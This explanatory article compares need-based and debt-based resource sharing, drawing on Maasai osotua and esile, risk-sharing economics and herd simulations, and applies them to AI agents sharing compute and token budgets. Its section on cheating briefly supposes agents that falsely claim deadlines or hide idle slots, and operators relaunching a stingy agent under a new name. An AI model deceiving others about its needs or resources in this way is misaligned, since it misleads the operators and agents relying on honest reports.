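# Need-based versus reciprocity-based resource sharing among cooperating AI agents

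## What are need-based and reciprocity-based sharing?

Need-based sharing and reciprocity-based sharing are two norms for deciding who gets help when parties hold resources separately and one runs short. Under a need-based norm, anyone who lacks something essential may ask for it, those who can spare it give it, and the recipient owes nothing in return. Under a reciprocity-based norm, parties help those who have helped before or are expected to help later. Anthropologists and economists have long studied these arrangements among people. The same choice now arises for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, often on computing resources they share with other agents.

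Two agents, a holder and a requester, share a compute cluster with two processors. The holder has already queued six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which will occupy both processors until about a minute before the reservation ends. The requester has six jobs of about three minutes each waiting behind them. The cluster discards any job unfinished when the reservation ends, so the requester completes nothing unless the holder gives up a slot. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, built this situation on a real job scheduler to see what five language models would do. Whether the holder should give up a slot depends on the norm the two agents follow and on what each counts as a need, which is the harder question to settle.

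### The rules

*What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* (Cronk and Aktipis, 2016) reduces need-based sharing to two rules. A party asks only when it is in need, and only for as much as it needs. A party that is asked gives as much of the requested amount as it can without putting itself in need. A need-based transfer is a gift made under these rules.

*In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* (Lightner, Pisor and Hagen, 2023) describes the exchange with a rule precise enough to program. Suppose the requester has x, the holder has y, and each needs at least m. If x is below m, the requester asks for m − x. If y is above m, the holder gives either the amount requested or its own surplus, y − m, whichever is smaller. Past exchanges don't affect the amount. For example, let m be 64 cattle, a figure that modellers use for the smallest herd that can support a family of about six. A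 herder with 58 cattle asks a partner with 80 for six and gets them. If the partner had only 67, he would give three, and the requester would still be below the minimum.

A debt-based transfer obliges the recipient to repay, so past transfers affect later ones. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) calls this system account-keeping and simulates it among herders. As before, a herder asks for help when its herd falls below 64, but the holder lends only if the requester has no outstanding debt and is in good standing, meaning it has never exceeded the tolerated delay in repaying one. The loan may not exceed a credit limit, and the borrower repays once it can do so without dropping below its own minimum.

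The norms differ in how they treat a herder who has already received help. Suppose the herder with 58 cattle receives six, and a second drought the next year reduces his herd to 57 before he can return them. Under need-based rules, he asks for seven more, and a partner with 76 gives them to him. Under debt-based rules, the partner checks the ledger, the record of what each has given and taken, and refuses because the herder still owes six. If the second year is good instead and the herd grows to 75, the herder returns six cattle under debt-based rules but keeps them all under need-based rules.

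### Osotua and esile

Both sets of rules come from the Maasai, herders in East Africa who practise the two side by side. They call a need-based partnership *osotua*, their word for an umbilical cord, and a debt *esile*. Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game*, liken osotua to a courtship. Prospective partners exchange small gifts for years before they commit to a partnership, which in principle lasts forever because their children inherit it. Partners must ask only when they are in genuine need, and only for as much as they need. The other partner should then give freely if he can spare it. If one partner is always needier, animals may go in one direction for decades, and the Maasai think it improper even to use the verb "to pay" about them.

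Under esile, a borrower repays a loan with an animal worth at least as much as the one lent. Heirs inherit unpaid debts. A creditor who forgives a debt may then call the debtor *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", which Aktipis and colleagues describe as a mild public reproach.

The Maasai also use osotua and esile for different purposes. A man who has lost his livestock to disease turns to an osotua partner. A man who is doing well enough but lacks an animal of the right colour for a ceremony asks for a loan, according to Cronk and colleagues. In the computer models, however, simulated debtors ask for loans only when their herds fall below the minimum. The models therefore use debt as disaster insurance, for which the Maasai mostly rely on osotua. This is a fair way to compare two rules, but it doesn't represent esile well.

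Debt-based transfers are the strictest form of reciprocity. In looser forms, people keep no exact accounts, as when neighbours help those who have generally been helpful. The line between reciprocity and need-based sharing is not perfectly clear. Osotua partners don't keep count of the cattle they give, but they do owe each other readiness to help, and Cronk and Aktipis point out that a person who has received help and later refuses it to others may find his own future requests unanswered.

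### Why pooling helps, and when it does not

Either norm can produce risk pooling, in which several parties share losses so that no single loss ruins any of them. As Cronk and Aktipis stress, pooling only redistributes risk. It does not make a drought less likely or a job shorter.

World Finance's *Correlated risks* considers two insurance policies, each with a one-in-ten chance of a $100 loss. The same numbers apply to two agents who agree to split every loss. Alone, each agent loses $100 with probability 0.1. If they split losses that strike independently, each loses $100 with probability 0.01, when both are hit, and $50 with probability 0.18. The expected loss stays at $10 each, but the chance of losing something almost doubles and the chance of losing the full $100 falls tenfold. This is an excellent trade for an agent that $100 would ruin and $50 would not. If the two losses always strike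 together, the agreement achieves nothing, because each agent still loses $100 one time in ten.

The general case needs one formula. Call a sudden loss or surge in demand that an agent did not choose a shock. Let n agents face shocks that each have variance s², a measure of how widely they swing, and let r be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together. Suppose every member bears the average of all the shocks, as in the textbook insurance pool of the course notes *Pooling and Insurance*. The total of the shocks has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², where the first term comes from the agents one by one and the second from every pair of them. Dividing by n² gives the variance of one agent's average share:

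(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten agents and unrelated shocks (r = 0), the variance is 0.1s², so the standard deviation, or typical swing, is about 32% of what an agent would face alone. With ten agents and r = 0.8, the variance is 0.82s² and the standard deviation is still 91% of what it would be alone. Adding more agents hardly helps when r = 0.8, because the variance approaches rs² as n grows. With a thousand agents, it would still be about 0.8s².

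The formula describes complete pooling. Need-based transfers pool less, because they move only enough to lift someone to the minimum and take only from surplus. But they also fail when shocks are correlated. If everyone is below the minimum at once, everyone asks and nobody has a surplus to give. Debt-based lenders have nothing to lend either. The Maasai deal with this by choosing partners whose luck differs from their own. People in the drought-prone lowlands look for osotua partners in the wetter highlands, which lowers r in the formula.

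AI agents can themselves cause their shortages to coincide. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one able to process six jobs a round and the other two. In a control test with no breakdown, agents running on one OpenAI model could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 went to the larger server. The ten it turned away then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups, and the jobs finished sooner when the experimenters hid the counts. Without any outside shock, the agents had reacted alike to similar information. This gives an operator (the person or organisation that deploys an agent and supplies its resources) some reason to doubt that many copies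 of one model will run short at different times.

Both norms suit parties whose needs fall at different times. Aktipis and colleagues argue that the difference between the norms then depends on how well the parties can predict those needs. If one always runs short on Tuesday and the other on Friday, they can agree on a balanced exchange and keep accounts easily. If neither knows when or how often shortages will come, a rule that cuts off a partner with an unpaid debt may do so in the middle of a series of shortages.

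### Need, demand and marginal value

A herder's need has a clear threshold, below which the family goes hungry. An AI agent has no such threshold until someone sets one, and the natural basis is its task. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality*, a laboratory study of how people divide resources, mentions experiments that define need as a threshold for a specific aim, a definition that also suits AI agents. The size of an agent's need is then the gap between what it can get and what its task requires. An agent with a deadline is in need when it can't get enough processor time before the cutoff to finish its required jobs. An agent on a token budget (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token) is in need when it will run out before it can deliver the work. An agent that serves a stream of tasks is in need when its queue grows too long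 for it to answer within the promised time.

These minimums are less definite than a hungry family's need for food. An agent short of tokens can write a briefer report or pass part of the work to a cheaper model, so somebody has to decide which version of the task counts as required. Need can be just as ambiguous in human sharing. Lightner and colleagues contrast a herder who asks for cattle after a drought with one who asks for cattle to pay bridewealth for an additional wife. Only the drought threatens survival, and a formal model would class the bridewealth request as cheating, though the herder's neighbours might not.

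Demand is what an agent would like to have, and for many tasks it has no obvious upper limit. An agent that searches code for faults can always run another search. But if it has already done what its operator required, it doesn't need more compute, so the need-based rules don't entitle it to any from other agents.

Marginal value, a third quantity, is how much one extra unit of a resource achieves for a given agent. In another of their test environments, Cassel and colleagues gave one agent 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its six batches of software tests at 8,000 units each. A second agent had no capacity and twelve batches that needed 1,000 units each. Moving 12,000 units to the second agent would let it complete all twelve batches, while the first agent would lose the capacity for one and a half of its own. If all batches matter equally, capacity is worth eight times as much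 to the second agent.

That argument rests on efficiency, which is not part of the need-based rules. Those rules require a holder to give only what it can spare without falling into need, and a holder whose six batches are all required has no surplus. Similarly, in the cluster example, cancelling one 18-minute job would free roughly enough time for all six of the requester's three-minute jobs, so the two agents together would finish eleven jobs instead of six. But if the holder's operator requires all six of its jobs, the holder may refuse without breaking the need-based norm. If the operator would be content with five, one slot is surplus and the holder should give it up.

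Under the debt-based rules, an agent the holder has never met owes nothing, so the holder has no recorded debt as grounds for refusal and may lend up to its credit limit. But nobody will renew the reservation, and if the borrower can never return the processor time, the loan is effectively a gift.

### How agents can cheat

What counts as cheating depends on the norm. Under need-based rules, greedy cheating means asking for help when not in need or asking for more than is needed. Stingy cheating means refusing a request when able to help. The terms follow *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* (2021), a set of experiments whose title states the main finding. On the cluster, a requester would be greedy if it claimed a deadline tonight for jobs that could wait until tomorrow. A holder would be stingy if it pretended not to have an idle slot.

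Under need-based rules, never giving anything back is not an offence. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, accepts that resources may therefore flow mostly one way, year after year, towards the unluckier partner. Under debt-based rules, failing to repay, or default, is the central offence, while asking without need hardly matters as long as the borrower repays. Refusing a partner in good standing still breaks debt-based rules, so stinginess is possible under both norms.

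The offences also differ in how they are detected. A lender discovers a default when the repayment doesn't arrive. Detecting greed or stinginess, according to Aktipis, requires knowing the size of the request and what both parties have. This is fairly easy among herders because, as Cronk and Aktipis put it, "it is difficult to hide a cow." A cluster's queue may be just as visible, but the agent making a request may be the only one that knows a job's deadline or how many more tokens a half-finished task requires.

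Carelessness is harder to classify, because a careless agent can end up in genuine need and ask for help without breaking the letter of the need-based rules. This can happen to a herder who takes foolish risks with his animals, or to an AI agent that uses up its token budget repeating a search that has already failed. An agent that expects rescue also has less reason to avoid trouble, a problem that insurers call moral hazard. The Maasai therefore expect an osotua partner to handle his herd with responsibility and restraint, as well as to make honest requests.

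## Why would a self-interested agent give to one in need?

Need-based rules require an agent with cattle or processor time to give some to one in need, with no promise of repayment. An altruist would follow these rules readily. A self-interested agent might follow them too, if it expects to be helped under the same rules when it is in need. Giving then works like paying an insurance premium, which makes need-based sharing less opposed to reciprocity than it seems.

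As Thomas and Worrall (2002) explain in *Gift-Giving, Quasi-Credit and Reciprocity*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins classed help in time of need as generalized reciprocity, in which a gift creates only a vague obligation and the return may never come. He distinguished it from balanced reciprocity, which breaks down if goods flow one way for long.

### The price of refusing

Economists asked whether such giving could last among people who care only about themselves and have no court to enforce a promise. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, found the best arrangement that two self-interested households with independent incomes could sustain. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, and Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, then studied arrangements in which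 today's transfer may depend on earlier events. In the basic version of these models, each party can see what the other has and nobody can store anything. The no-storage assumption fits processor time, since nobody can save an idle hour on a cluster for tomorrow. A party that refuses to give when it should loses all future help, and from then on each lives on its own income.

The holder therefore weighs what giving costs today against what it would lose later. Let d be the weight it puts on the next period, so that a benefit one period away counts for d times as much as the same benefit now, a benefit two periods away for d², and so on. These weights add up to d/(1 − d). Giving pays if

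utility lost by giving today ≤ d/(1 − d) × average gain per period from staying in the arrangement

Utility here means how much the resource benefits its owner. For an AI agent, it can be the value of the work the resource makes possible.

Suppose that each period a coin toss gives one of two agents 10 units and the other 2. Utility is the square root of what an agent holds, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Full sharing leaves each with 6. The lucky agent's utility falls from 3.162 to 2.449, a loss of about 0.713, while the unlucky agent's rises from 1.414 to 2.449, a gain of about 1.035. Each agent expects to be lucky half the time, so sharing raises each agent's expected utility by (1.035 − 0.713)/2, or about 0.161 per period. For the lucky agent to be willing to share, the future must count for at least 0.713/0.161, or about 4.4 periods, which requires d to be at least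 about 0.82. Laczó (2008), in *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing*, derives the general formula for this threshold, which is today's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the expected gain per period.

Impatience can make d less than 1, but so can the chance that the arrangement will end, as Ligon and colleagues note. Two perfectly patient agents with an 18% chance of parting after each period have a d of 0.82. For such agents, d/(1 − d) is the expected number of further periods together, and the lucky agent should share fully if it expects at least four or five.

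The threshold is lower when need is more acute. If utility is the logarithm of holdings, which falls much more steeply as holdings approach zero, the same two agents can share fully with a d of only about 0.63. Laczó proves that greater risk aversion always lowers the threshold when the total to be shared is constant, as it is here. If every unit of compute were equally useful to both agents, sharing would gain them nothing on average, so neither would have a selfish reason to give.

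Sharing requires a longer relationship when shortages are rare. In an example from Thomas and Worrall, each of two households earns 1,000 in a normal period and 500 with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and utility is logarithmic. One household earns more than the other in only 18% of periods. Full sharing then requires a d of about 0.965, or about 27 further periods. So an agent whose partner rarely runs short has little to gain from a short relationship.

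The argument also assumes that neither agent is much luckier than the other over time. If the coin is biased so that one agent gets the 10 units more than about 59% of the time, equal sharing leaves that agent worse off on average, and it won't agree however patient it is. It might still agree to smaller gifts, but expected future help poorly explains osotua partnerships in which only one partner gives animals for decades.

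A high enough d lets self-interested agents sustain giving, but it doesn't guarantee that they will start. If neither agent expects the other to give, neither has a reason to go first, so refusing every request is also stable. The years of small gifts that precede an osotua partnership may be one way to build the trust needed to start.

### Why gifts shrink and turn partly into loans

When d falls below 0.82 in the coin-toss example, the agents can't sustain gifts of 4 units but can sustain smaller ones, because the first unit given is the smallest loss to the lucky agent and the biggest help to the unlucky one. At d = 0.75, the lucky agent will give up to about 2.5 units, and at d = 0.7, up to about 1.5. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives a test for whether any gift can be sustained, and in this example no gift passes once d drops to about 0.62.

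Smaller gifts provide less insurance, but a promise of repayment can restore some of it. Thomas and Worrall illustrate this with their two households, setting d to 20/21, or about 0.95. A household that earns 1,000 when the other earns 500 would have to give 250 to share fully. That would lower its utility today by 0.288 in return for future benefits worth only 0.212, so it refuses. The largest pure gift it will make is about 177, which leaves it with 823 and the other household with 677.

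If the recipient can pay something back in quiet periods, when both households earn the same, the better-off household has an extra reason to help. In the best arrangement, it transfers about 238, leaving the households with 762 and 738, which is close to full sharing. In return, the recipient pays about 17 in each later period when both earn 1,000, and about 8 when both earn 500. These payments make quiet periods slightly unequal, but they do little harm because they are small and the households are equally well off, while the larger transfer arrives when one of them badly needs it.

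Repayments continue until the next period in which only one household has bad luck. If the same household is hit again, it receives another 238, its old obligation lapses and its repayments start over. If the other household is hit, the roles reverse. On these figures, a recipient returns an average of about 75 before the next such shock, a little under a third of what it received, so the transfer is mostly a gift and partly a loan.

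In simulations with debt-based rules, a herder who still owed for one misfortune would get no help after a second. If two self-interested households designed their arrangement well, each would still help the other in full after a second misfortune, but unlike osotua partners, they would want something back in good years.

Repayment also makes some help possible between parties who could not sustain pure gifts. In the same example, pure gifts become impossible once d falls below about 0.92. With repayments, Ligon and colleagues find that some sharing survives until d falls to about 0.855. The coin-toss agents can't use repayment because one of them is always short, so they never have a quiet period in which to repay, and their gifts simply shrink as d falls.

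Self-interest may not fully explain why people share. Ligon and colleagues found that their model matched consumption in three Indian villages better than one with gifts alone. But in *Altruism, Insurance, and Costly Solidarity Commitments*, Barrett, Nourani and colleagues used an experiment in Ghana to reject two central predictions of models that assume pure self-interest, and they had to add altruism to the model. Thomas and Worrall answer that altruism alone wouldn't explain why people so often lend when they could give.

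### Giving because the partner matters

An agent may also give because its own prospects depend on the recipient's. Biologists call this interdependence. Aktipis adapts a well-known rule from evolutionary biology, William Hamilton's condition for helping a relative: help if relatedness exceeds the cost to the giver divided by the benefit to the recipient. She replaces relatedness with the giver's stake in the recipient, meaning how much the giver's own success depends on the recipient's, and writes benefit divided by cost as relative need. The giver should then help if

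stake > 1 / relative need

In the coin-toss example, 4 units are worth about 1.45 times as much to the unlucky agent as to the lucky one, so the lucky agent should give them if its stake exceeds 0.69. A single unit is worth almost twice as much to the unlucky agent, so a stake of about 0.51 is enough. If the unlucky agent had nothing, one unit would be worth about six times as much to it, and a stake of just over 0.16 would be enough. An agent with only a slight interest in another's welfare can therefore have good reason to help in an emergency and none to help otherwise, which is roughly how need-based rules distribute help.

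Giving can serve an agent's own interest even if nobody keeps accounts. Lightner and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a herder who keeps a needy partner alive has someone to turn to later. Suppose that an agent left with only 2 units shuts down for good. If the lucky agent refuses to help, it will face every future shortage alone and lose 0.161 a period, the same amount it would lose if its partner had cut it off in retaliation.

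But the survivor must still be willing to help when its turn comes, so this case depends on the first argument for giving. The stake is more secure when the recipient benefits the giver simply by doing its own work. If one agent writes code and another tests it, the first has good reason to pass on spare tokens when the tester runs short, because untested code may be useless to both. Aktipis notes that a stake can also be negative, as it is between competitors. For example, an agent bidding against another for a contract does better if its rival runs out of compute.

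### Agents with short lives, no memory and many copies

The economic models assume that households live forever. Ligon and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a family continues through its children. But many AI agents last for only one session, carry no record of it into the next, and run alongside any number of identical copies. Each of these facts weakens, in a different way, the case for giving.

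If both agents know which round will be their last, the holder has no reason to give in that round. It also loses nothing by refusing in the round before, since no help was coming anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The two agents on the shared cluster are in this position if they will never meet after the reservation ends, so giving up a slot brings the holder no future help. If the ending is uncertain, giving can still benefit the holder, provided that the agents can expect enough further rounds. The coin-toss agents need to expect four or five, which a long session might contain. Agents that rarely run short could need 27 or more, which is probably too many even for a long session.

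Lack of memory undermines self-interested giving even when two agents meet a thousand times. Such agents give because refusing would lose them future help. If its partner can't remember the refusal, an agent that refuses keeps its 10 units today and still gets help tomorrow. Language models can react to earlier moves in repeated games, but only if their input includes those moves. To sustain pure gifts, agents need to know only whether anyone has wrongly refused. To sustain the mixture of gift and loan in Thomas and Worrall's example, they also need to know who last received help. Need-based giving sustained by self-interest therefore requires some record, but not a tally of everything given and taken.

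An operator whose agent has a reputation for stinginess can easily escape it by starting a copy under a new name. Krueger and Uhlig (2003), in *Competitive Risk Sharing Contracts with One-Sided Commitment*, study people who can leave one insurer and join another with no loss of reputation, and show that partial or even full insurance is still possible. But the insurers in their model cannot leave the contract, and two agents that can both disappear have no such committed party to rely on. Copying can also cause trouble for honest agents, because if one that has often helped others is copied until there are five, it isn't obvious whether all five may draw on its reputation.

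Interdependence gives an agent little reason to keep a partner running if the partner's operator can restart it in seconds from a saved copy. The loss from a shutdown is likely to be unfinished work, which matters to the agent holding the resource only if it can use that work. Interdependence is a stronger reason to give when agents share a task, because each has an immediate stake in the other. The coding agent should help its tester even if both will be shut down within the hour and keep no memories.

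### Who could carry the relationship

One could reply that the operator's interests matter here, rather than the agent's. An operator may run thousands of sessions over several years, much as a Maasai family outlives each of its herders. When the same operator owns both agents, the problem largely disappears. Sharing raises the coin-toss agents' combined utility from about 4.58 to 4.90 in every period, so an operator that values their work equally will want them to share however briefly they run.

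When the agents have different operators, the reply depends on three more conditions. The agent must care about its operator's later sessions, either because it was instructed to or because its developer trained it to. Other agents must be able to tell whose agent it is. The two operators must also meet often enough for a refusal to matter. On a cluster with thousands of users, a given pair may hardly ever meet again, in which case a refusal has consequences only if other users learn about it.

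The underlying model is a less convincing candidate. A developer could train every copy to help any agent in need, and the copies would then help one another without keeping records. But this would be a habit of generosity, which agents built on other models could exploit. A model's reputation also isn't a good substitute for an agent's own record. If others refused to help any agent running on a model because one of them had been stingy, they would punish thousands of innocent operators, and the guilty operator would bear only a small part of the punishment.

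A persistent account seems the most practical of the three. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, models an insurance platform that tracks the future benefit it has promised each member, and suggests that a digital platform could store this as a token balance. An agent's balance could outlast any session and pass to its successor. The platform can also require a deposit before members know whether they will be lucky, which makes it less tempting to refuse to pay in later.

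Deposits would make sharing much easier to sustain among the coin-toss agents. Suppose each agent places 2 units with a platform before the toss, which is the most it can be sure of having. A lucky agent that refuses to share then forfeits its deposit and keeps 8 units instead of 10. The gain from refusing falls from 0.713 to about 0.379, and full sharing needs a d of only about 0.70. A deposit of 4 units would eliminate the gain from refusing, even in an agent's last round, but an agent that may receive only 2 units can't pay it unless its operator advances the rest. Deposits also reduce what an operator gains by restarting an agent under a new name after it refuses to share, because the new agent must pay a deposit too.

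A common store of resources can also give agents a reason to share. Ábrahám and Laczó (2017), in *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage*, add such a store to the models of Kocherlakota and others, and bar anyone who defaults from using it. A larger store makes sharing easier to sustain because a defaulter has more to lose. Operators could build one from unspent token budgets, but not from processor time, which can't be saved for later. Private savings have the opposite effect, because an agent with its own reserves loses less if it is excluded.

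All these arrangements work more easily when members can see what the others have. Karaivanov finds that deposits do nothing to stop a member with a high income from reporting a low one. The member pays the deposit before it knows its income, so the amount is the same whether it then tells the truth or lies.

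## Which rule keeps more agents alive in simulations?

Self-interest can sustain some giving, but this doesn't show which rule better protects the agents who follow it. Researchers have compared the rules using simulated herders who always follow the one they are given, so any difference in survival comes from the rule itself. Aktipis, Cronk and de Aguiar (2011) built the first of these models in *Risk-Pooling and Herd Survival*, and later modellers kept most of its parameter values.

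### The herd model

The model has two families, each with a herd of 70 cattle. Every year, each herd grows by a random percentage that averages 3.4%. It then has a 10% chance of losing cattle to drought or disease, which kills 30% of the herd on average. A herder left with fewer than 64 cattle asks his partner for help, and the partner responds as the pair's rule requires. If a herd stays below 64 for two years running, even after any transfers, the family leaves the simulation for good. No herd can exceed 600.

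Disasters kill 3% of the cattle in an average year, which almost cancels the growth. A herd of 70 that loses 30% falls to 49 and needs about eight years of average growth to get back to 64. A herd needs about 92 cattle to still have 64 after such a loss. Growing from 70 to 92 also takes about eight years, and the chance of eight years without a disaster is only 43%. More than half of the herders will therefore face a disaster before their herds are big enough to withstand a typical one.

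The 2016 paper by Aktipis and colleagues, which added debt to the model, gives a 30% chance of a 10% loss. This is almost certainly a slip, because the 2011 model used a 10% chance of a 30% loss, and so did two later versions, by Hao, Armbruster and Hütt (2015), in *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, and by Kayser (2018), in *The Economics of Need-based Transfers*. The 2016 paper also reports tests with yearly risks from zero to 20%, which would leave out its own standard case if that were 30%. A public catalogue of simulation models lists no code for the model of Aktipis and colleagues, so readers can't check the figures there. Disasters kill 3% of the cattle a year on average either way, but the order matters because a 10% loss takes a herd of 70 only to 63, one below the minimum, and a year's growth usually makes up the difference.

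### One exchange under both rules

Suppose a drought leaves the requester with 50 cattle while the holder has 90. Under need-based rules, the requester asks for 14. The holder has a surplus of 26, so he gives all 14, which leaves herds of 64 and 76. Both families survive, but the gift leaves the holder less protected against later losses. Losing 30% of his herd would have left him with 63 cattle before the gift, but the same loss afterward would leave him with 53, and he would have to ask for help himself.

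Under debt-based rules, a requester with a clean record and enough credit gets the same 14 cattle. But if the holder's credit limit is ten, the requester ends up with 60. His herd grows to about 62 the next year, which is still too few, and he can't borrow again because he owes ten, so his family drops out. A limit of 12 would have saved him. If he had still owed a single cow from an earlier loan, he would have received nothing.

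Even a requester who gets the full loan is at risk, because repaying it takes so long. A herd of 64 grows by about two cattle a year. To repay the whole debt at once, he must first build his herd to 78, which takes about six years. Repaying two cattle a year takes seven. Lenders in the 2016 model tolerate a delay of only five years, and *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks* (Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis, 2021) keeps that limit in its own version. An honest borrower with average luck can therefore lose his good standing. He also has a 47% chance of suffering another disaster within six years, when he probably still owes cattle and can't borrow.

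### Results for pairs

In 2011, Aktipis, Cronk and de Aguiar compared need-based pairs of herders with pairs that never exchanged cattle and pairs that asked or gave at random. They had not yet simulated debt. To keep the comparison fair, they took the random rates from the need-based runs, in which, Kayser reports, herders asked about a third of the time and for 12 cattle on average. The need-based pairs survived longest. The amount of giving alone could not explain their advantage, so it also mattered that cattle moved when one partner was short and the other had some to spare.

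In the 2016 simulations, need-based pairs had the highest survival, followed by debt-based pairs and then pairs without exchange. Aktipis and colleagues also measured how strongly partners' survival times were correlated, and they used the Gini coefficient to measure wealth inequality. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything.

| Rule | Correlation between partners' survival times | Gini coefficient |
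|---|---|---|
| Need-based | 0.54 | 0.418 |
| Debt-based | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| No exchange | about 0 | 0.576 |

The correlations show that need-based partners' outcomes were more closely linked. The survival results indicate that these partners were better off, which the correlations alone can't prove, since two herds that always died in the same year would have a correlation of 1. The need-based Gini coefficient is close to 0.42, the average for a sample of real herding societies, but this is weak support for the model because real herders also move animals through loans, marriages and sales.

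The gap between the two rules was widest when disasters killed 20% to 30% of a herd and struck in 5% to 10% of years. The standard case, with 30% losses in 10% of years, falls within both ranges, so it shows a larger advantage for need-based giving than most other conditions would. Under either rule, every herd survived when losses were very mild and died when they were very severe. Between these extremes, need-based herders always lasted longer.

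Both rules also depend on partners following them. Aktipis and colleagues varied generosity, the probability that a holder grants a request that the rule requires him to grant. Below 80%, neither rule consistently did better than no exchange, and need-based giving lost its lead over debt-based giving. An AI agent that overlooked one request in four by mistake would fall below that threshold.

### Is need-based giving a dominant strategy?

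Aktipis and colleagues call the need-based rule "dominant" over account-keeping, but they also compare the choice to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has no strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. The two descriptions are compatible only if "dominant" means that two partners do better when both give according to need than when both keep accounts.

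The rules suggest why a mixed pair would do badly. A need-based herder never repays a loan, because his rule doesn't include repayment. His account-keeping partner then refuses him all further help, while the need-based herder keeps helping whenever he can. The account-keeper gains at first, but he is letting his only source of help die. Either herder would have been safer following his partner's rule.

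An agent that adopts need-based sharing alone, among others that keep accounts, may die sooner. The agents have to switch together, and each has to know that the others are switching. Aktipis and colleagues think that a shared norm such as osotua gives people this knowledge. An operator can do the same for its own agents by writing one rule into all of them, but agents with different operators would need some public agreement.

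Kayser finds a similar structure in the choice between helping and refusing. In a single round, refusing is always safer, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the partner may die if refused, and then can't help later. When Kayser scores each choice by how long the player can expect to live, some combinations of the giver's loss and the recipient's gain turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Others turn it into a harmony game, in which helping is best whatever the partner does. Among herders too, then, a giver may have a selfish reason to keep the recipient alive.

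### Whom to ask in a larger network

*Need-based transfers on a network* (Hao, Armbruster and colleagues, 2015) simulated herders who, when in need, could make one request a year, either to a random partner or to their wealthiest partner. Asking the wealthiest generally kept more herds alive, since a random partner may have nothing to spare. Having more partners helped in both cases, but enlarging the network helped only those who asked the wealthiest.

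According to Kayser, when every herder had a tie to every other, increasing the group from five herders to seven improved survival considerably, but increasing it from ten to a hundred made almost no difference. Operators may not need a very large pool to get most of the protection.

Campennì and colleagues report that survival keeps improving as networks grow from 30 herders to 100. One of their measures, the share of runs in which at least one herder survives for a century, would rise with size even if nobody shared. If each herder had an independent 5% chance of surviving, at least one would do so in 79% of runs with 30 herders and in over 99% of runs with 100. Their finding that herders' average survival rate also rose with network size is better evidence that larger networks help.

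Aktipis and colleagues praise the need-based rule for its simplicity, because a herder has to know only the size of his own herd, while an account-keeper must remember past loans. This makes the rule attractive for AI agents without memory. But an agent that asks its wealthiest partner must also know what all its partners have.

Asking the wealthiest partner for help can leave fewer agents alive. Suppose four herders have 44, 54, 74 and 84 cattle, each needs at least 64, and a holder must cover a request in full or give nothing, as in Kayser's models. If the herder with 54 asks the richest for ten, the richest is left with 74. The herder with 44 then needs 20, but nobody can spare more than ten, so he drops out. If the herder with 54 asks the one with 74 instead, the richest can still give 20 to the herder with 44. All four survive, but each has exactly 64 cattle, so none can help when the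 next disaster comes.

Kayser and Armbruster (2019), in *Social optima of need-based transfers*, found that matching each shortage to the smallest sufficient surplus saved the most herders at first, but left many of them close to the minimum and harmed survival in the long run. In a version of the model where new herders replace those who drop out, Kayser measured average lifespans of about 207 rounds when herders asked the richest partner and 87 when they asked the one with the smallest sufficient surplus. In a test on the original cattle model, herders did best when they asked the richest partner in ordinary years and switched to close matching only when disaster struck at least 15% of them.

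The pattern of ties mattered even more. When Kayser let herders form ties with whoever already had the most partners, average lifespans fell to between 21 and 24 rounds, no matter which partner they asked. Popular herders got so many requests that they couldn't build up reserves, and the others had few other partners to ask. When new ties went to those with the fewest partners, lifespans rose to as much as 243 rounds. A group of AI agents that all turn to one coordinating agent for spare tokens could have the same weakness.

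Campennì and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their smaller networks, herders survived better when some of them were highly connected hubs. They suggest that such networks contain modules, closely knit groups that keep trouble from spreading, but they also note that these networks had more ties per herder. More ties help in any case, and Kayser designed the comparison of survival under different attachment rules to keep the average number of ties roughly constant. Herders in the Campennì study also asked their wealthiest partner for help, while Kayser's asked a random partner among those able to give it. Hao and colleagues had already found that irregular networks raise survival when herders ask the wealthiest partner and lower it when they ask entirely at random. On this evidence, hubs are a risk unless agents have plenty of other partners.

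### When disasters strike everyone at once

Campennì and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the two rules. They simulated 30 to 100 herders for 100 years and varied the probability that a loss would hit every herd at once. They connected the herders in three kinds of network. In a regular network, every herder has the same number of partners. A small-world network adds some long-distance ties, so that a short chain of acquaintances connects any two herders. In a preferential-attachment network, newcomers tend to join those who already have many partners, which produces hubs. They ran each combination of settings 10,000 times, enough to detect even tiny differences between the rules.

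Need-based giving did better than debt-based giving, but often only slightly. When 10% of losses hit everyone, a randomly chosen need-based run in a small-world network of 30 herders had about a 55% chance of beating a randomly chosen debt-based run, where 50% would mean no difference. With 100 herders, the chance was 52%. The table shows the number of settings in which need-based giving kept at least 5% more herds alive, based on the percentages that Campennì and colleagues report.

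| Probability that a loss hits everyone | Small-world | Regular | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 12 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
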